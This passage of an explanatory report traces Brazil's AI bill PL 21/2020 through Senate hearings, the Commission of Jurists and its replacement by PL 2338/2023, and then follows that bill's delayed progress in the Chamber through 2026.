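Expert systems are again the difficult case. The EU's AI Act also uses the verb "infer", and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) interprets the Act as excluding traditional systems of human-written rules, even complex and risky ones, with a possible exception for expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from a large knowledge base. But that interpretation relies partly on an explanatory recital in the Act, which excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Without similar guidance, a Brazilian court would have more room to decide that applying 300 rules to a loan application is inference.

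The wording may still change. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* reports that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the bill, was still preparing his report in June 2026. Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reports that a council of Congress was still debating the bill on 3 August. At that point, the Senate's definition was the latest that either house had approved.

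## How the bill stalled in the Senate and what the society said next

Supporters of PL 21/2020 wanted the Senate to vote quickly. In November 2021 the Joint Parliamentary Front for Entrepreneurship, a group of pro-business legislators, asked the Senate's leadership to move the bill forward and urged senators to approve it. Three days earlier Senator Rodrigo Cunha had asked that the science committee examine it first. The Senate never voted on his request, which lapsed in August 2023, according to the Senate's register for the bill.

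### Three bills and a commission of jurists

On 3 February 2022, the day of the formal reading, the Senate's presidency joined PL 21/2020 to two bills by senators. Styvenson Valentim's PL 5051/2019 set out principles for the use of AI, and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's PL 872/2021 dealt with the same subject. Senators examine joined bills together, and when they approve one text the others normally lapse, so PL 21/2020 could now fail without anyone voting against it.

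The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, then created the Commission of Jurists to draft a substitute text for all three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission held hearings on four days in April and May 2022. Because the decision to replace the Chamber's wording had already been made, the hearings dealt with what the replacement should contain.

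### Computer scientists at the first hearing

The opening panel, on 28 April, discussed whether a law needed a definition of AI and whether it should regulate the technology or the risks of automated decisions. Three of the five witnesses were computer scientists, but none spoke for the SBC. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Cueva introduces Ig Bittencourt as a professor at the Federal University of Alagoas and Tanara Lauschner as a professor at the Federal University of Amazonas. Neither mentioned the society. The third, Virgílio Almeida, taught at the Federal University of Minas Gerais.

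Bittencourt described a tool his group had built to give schoolchildren feedback on their writing, for which they had tested more than 80 algorithms. He said that developers often reuse components whose workings they can't see, and that the fault may lie in a part that isn't AI, such as a self-driving car's processor that responds too slowly. He therefore wanted the law to address how a machine behaves and how that affects people before it addressed the engineering. He asked for transparency about how developers built a system, how they designed it to change, why it reached a decision and what effects it had.

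Bittencourt also warned against limiting the law to machine learning. He said an older expert system had once given a diabetic patient a fatal dose of insulin. PL 21/2020 would probably not have covered such a system. Bittencourt did not point this out, although Ana Frazão, a commission member, had asked the witnesses which parts of the bill worried them most.

Lauschner said that researchers often build a second model to explain an opaque one, but the second can be just as opaque. She wanted more investment in research and training so that developers could meet the standards legislators had in mind. She described the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, as a law of principles with some technical parts, but did not say whether PL 21/2020 was a good law of that kind.

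Almeida spoke more directly about regulation, comparing AI with medicines and arguing that companies that profit from a product should not simply regulate themselves. But he worried about how fast Brazil was moving. He knew of no other country that had put such a law into practice, and he feared that a hasty law would make it harder to respond to later technologies. He wanted existing agencies to enforce the law because Brazil had already struggled to set up and staff its data protection authority.

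Loren Spíndola of ABES defended a principle-based text, citing Linda, a system that analyses infrared images for signs of breast cancer. The health regulator, Anvisa, had examined Linda's accuracy and transparency without an AI law in place. She thought this showed that Brazil was already close to the American model, in which each agency regulates its own sector under common principles.

Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, responded with the example of an American cancer program that, by her account, had been trained on hypothetical cases written by doctors at one leading hospital. She said she knew a woman whose doctor had removed her breasts on the program's advice, and that the surgery later proved unnecessary. She asked what criteria Anvisa had used and whether each agency should invent its own rules on data quality and bias. Spíndola replied that training a system on so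 little data was irresponsible, and that Anvisa had required a doctor to make the final decision when using Linda.

The reply shows that a capable regulator can set sensible conditions, but that doesn't help much with software that nobody inspects before use, such as a program that screens job applicants. Aranha's question was a strong argument for putting general duties in the law itself, and PL 21/2020 had few of them.

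### Why the Senate started again

The commission's final report was added to the files of the three bills on 8 December 2022. It fills more than 900 pages of the Senate's official journal. The jurists had written their draft as a substitute for the existing bills, but in 2023 Pacheco introduced it as a new bill, PL 2338/2023.

This changed which house would decide the final text. Under Article 65 of Brazil's constitution, a bill that the second house amends returns to the house where it began. If senators had rewritten PL 21/2020, the Chamber could have rejected their changes. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the Senate will decide on any changes that the Chamber makes. The bill's register does not record whether this was Pacheco's reason.

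The jurists' draft also differed from PL 21/2020 in substance. It gave people affected by AI a list of rights and gave suppliers and operators duties that increased with the risk. Lucas Borges de Carvalho, of the data protection authority, told senators in October 2023 that the draft's high-risk uses included employment, health care and border control, and that its penalties resembled those of the data protection law. Amending PL 21/2020 to include all this would have left little of its original ten articles.

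André Lucas Fernandes, the director of IP.rec, argued most bluntly for replacing the older bills. He said at the same hearing that they had historical value, but that research since 2019 had left them dated and useless for regulation (Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023)). He rejected the idea that a general law could contain only principles, and argued that clear duties would make innovation safer and more predictable. But he thought the new bill was unfinished. One article seemed to make companies liable without proof of fault, but he feared that the exceptions in the next article could leave that rule with no practical effect.

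Other critics thought the jurists had followed Europe too closely. RedeGN's opinion article *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* described their draft as strongly inspired by a model that had itself been criticized, presumably the European Union's AI Act. The article's title called for Brazil to take a leading role. In February 2023, ABES asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' text before holding a broad public consultation.

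Fabro Steibel, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, had raised a similar concern at the 2022 hearing, though he admired the European proposal's graded scale of risk. He said Brazil would have to adapt the proposal completely because the country's software industry and social problems were different. Police use of facial recognition, he said, raised different questions in a country with more deeply rooted racism. He also wanted the law to encourage useful, low-risk systems, such as an autonomous vehicle that checks whether soil is moist enough for planting.

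Gustavo Zaniboni, of the data governance association govDADOS, objected in 2023 to fixing risk levels in advance. He argued that if the law treated biometrics as high-risk, it would put face scans that unlock phones in the same class as cameras that track people through the streets. He also pointed out that a company could avoid the law by choosing a cruder program that was worse for the public but did not count as AI. The second objection also applies to PL 21/2020.

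The complaint about copying is only partly fair. The graded duties resembled the European ones, but Borges de Carvalho said the bill's structure also mirrored Brazil's data protection law, including its governance programmes and its rules on reporting security incidents. However, that law had also borrowed a good deal from Europe.

### André Carvalho's evidence for the SBC

In August 2023 the Senate sent PL 21/2020, PL 2338/2023 and four other bills to a new temporary committee, chaired by Carlos Viana, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The committee was supposed to finish within 120 days but took until December 2024. It held ten public hearings in October and November 2023 and four more in 2024. According to the register, a witness represented the SBC at only one of them.

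That witness was André Carvalho, who had signed the 2021 note on Bismarck's draft. The register lists him on 18 October as the director of a mathematics and computing institute at the University of São Paulo. On 19 October he spoke as the representative of the SBC's president, Thais Batista, so only his second appearance counts as evidence given for the society.

Carvalho said he would turn to a different subject, the opportunities that regulation should avoid blocking. Most of his talk was about money and people. He cited a forecast that the world AI market would reach $2.5 trillion in 2032. In 2022, Latin America and the Middle East together accounted for only 14.26% of the market. Argentina appeared on his chart of the countries with the most private investment in AI, but Brazil did not.

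Carvalho was especially worried that new graduates and university lecturers were leaving for jobs abroad. Brazil trained slightly fewer AI specialists than the Netherlands, which has less than a tenth of its population. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in China ranked the University of São Paulo fifth in the world for its number of leading AI researchers, but Carvalho said that 60 people at one university could not make Brazil a major force. In a more recent index, Brazil ranked 21st for talent and 35th overall.

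He turned to the law only at the end. He said Brazil needed regulation that prevented abuses, but it also had to create opportunities to develop AI and play a leading role in the world. Otherwise, the country might end up with excellent regulation and no strong AI of its own.

People on both sides of the dispute could have accepted this call for balance. Carvalho did not mention PL 21/2020 or PL 2338/2023. He also did not say whether he preferred principles to detailed duties, how the law should define AI, or whether an injured person should have to prove fault. His warning about blocking opportunities sounds closer to the industry's case, but he used his figures mainly to argue for more investment and training. Gomes took them that way and thanked him for showing the need to invest and to train and keep talented people.

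Other witnesses that morning disagreed about how dangerous regulation was. The computer scientist Nina da Hora called it disinformation to claim that the proposed rules could paralyse science and technology. Marcelo Finger, who taught computer science at the University of São Paulo, focused on bans, which he thought did not work. He contrasted Italy's short-lived ban on ChatGPT with the agreement between Hollywood's studios and screenwriters, which let both sides use AI under set conditions. Carvalho stressed the risk of lost opportunities far more than da Hora did, but their evidence doesn't conflict, because he had not suggested that regulation must hold back research.

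### How PL 21/2020 ended

PL 21/2020 stayed on the committee's agenda, but the discussion was now about its replacement. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister and the committee's vice-chair, proposed a complete alternative text in November 2023, and Gomes adopted part of it. In his report of 7 June 2024, Gomes recommended that the Senate approve a new version of PL 2338/2023 and declare PL 21/2020 *prejudicado* (made moot by another decision). He repeated this recommendation in every later version of the report.

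The committee put off its vote several times. In July 2024 Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. In September senators held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, with witnesses from the National Confederation of Industry and an American technology trade group. By the time the committee voted, senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024).

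The committee approved the text on 5 December after the government and opposition reached a deal. Their dispute, which did not involve PL 21/2020, was about passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, and Gomes removed some of the disputed wording, Brasil de Fato reported. The committee approved the text by symbolic vote, in which members do not record their individual positions.

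The full Senate approved PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Because of that vote, it declared PL 21/2020, which had been in the Senate for more than three years, and six other bills moot and archived them. Senators never voted separately on the Chamber's text, although Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as "rejected".

The approved replacement sorts AI systems into risk levels according to their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and applies different rules to each level. It was much closer than PL 21/2020 to what Carvalho and his co-signatories had recommended in their 2021 note, though they were not writing on behalf of the SBC.

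### PL 2338/2023 in the Chamber

PL 2338/2023 then went to the Chamber. In May 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee to examine it, with Luísa Canziani as chair. Canziani, now a member of the Social Democratic Party (PSD), had written the 2021 substitute text of PL 21/2020. Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur, Congresso em Foco reported. Ribeiro, not Canziani, drafts the text that the committee will vote on.

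The committee's work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), began with the concept of AI and the possible models of regulation, the same questions that had divided people over PL 21/2020. The plan included speakers from China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom so that Europe would not be the only foreign example. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

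The plan gave Ribeiro until 25 November 2025 to prepare his opinion and scheduled the committee's debate and vote for November and December. His report was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, more than six months after the deadline. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta said that day that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Motta has a practical reason to seek agreement first, because the constitutional rule on amendments lets senators undo any changes the Chamber makes. The Chamber also has a related bill, PL 6237/2025, to consider.

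In July 2026, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies therefore still had no general AI law while they adapted to the electoral court's stricter requirements for the campaign. Almost five years after the Chamber approved PL 21/2020, neither that bill nor its replacement had become law.
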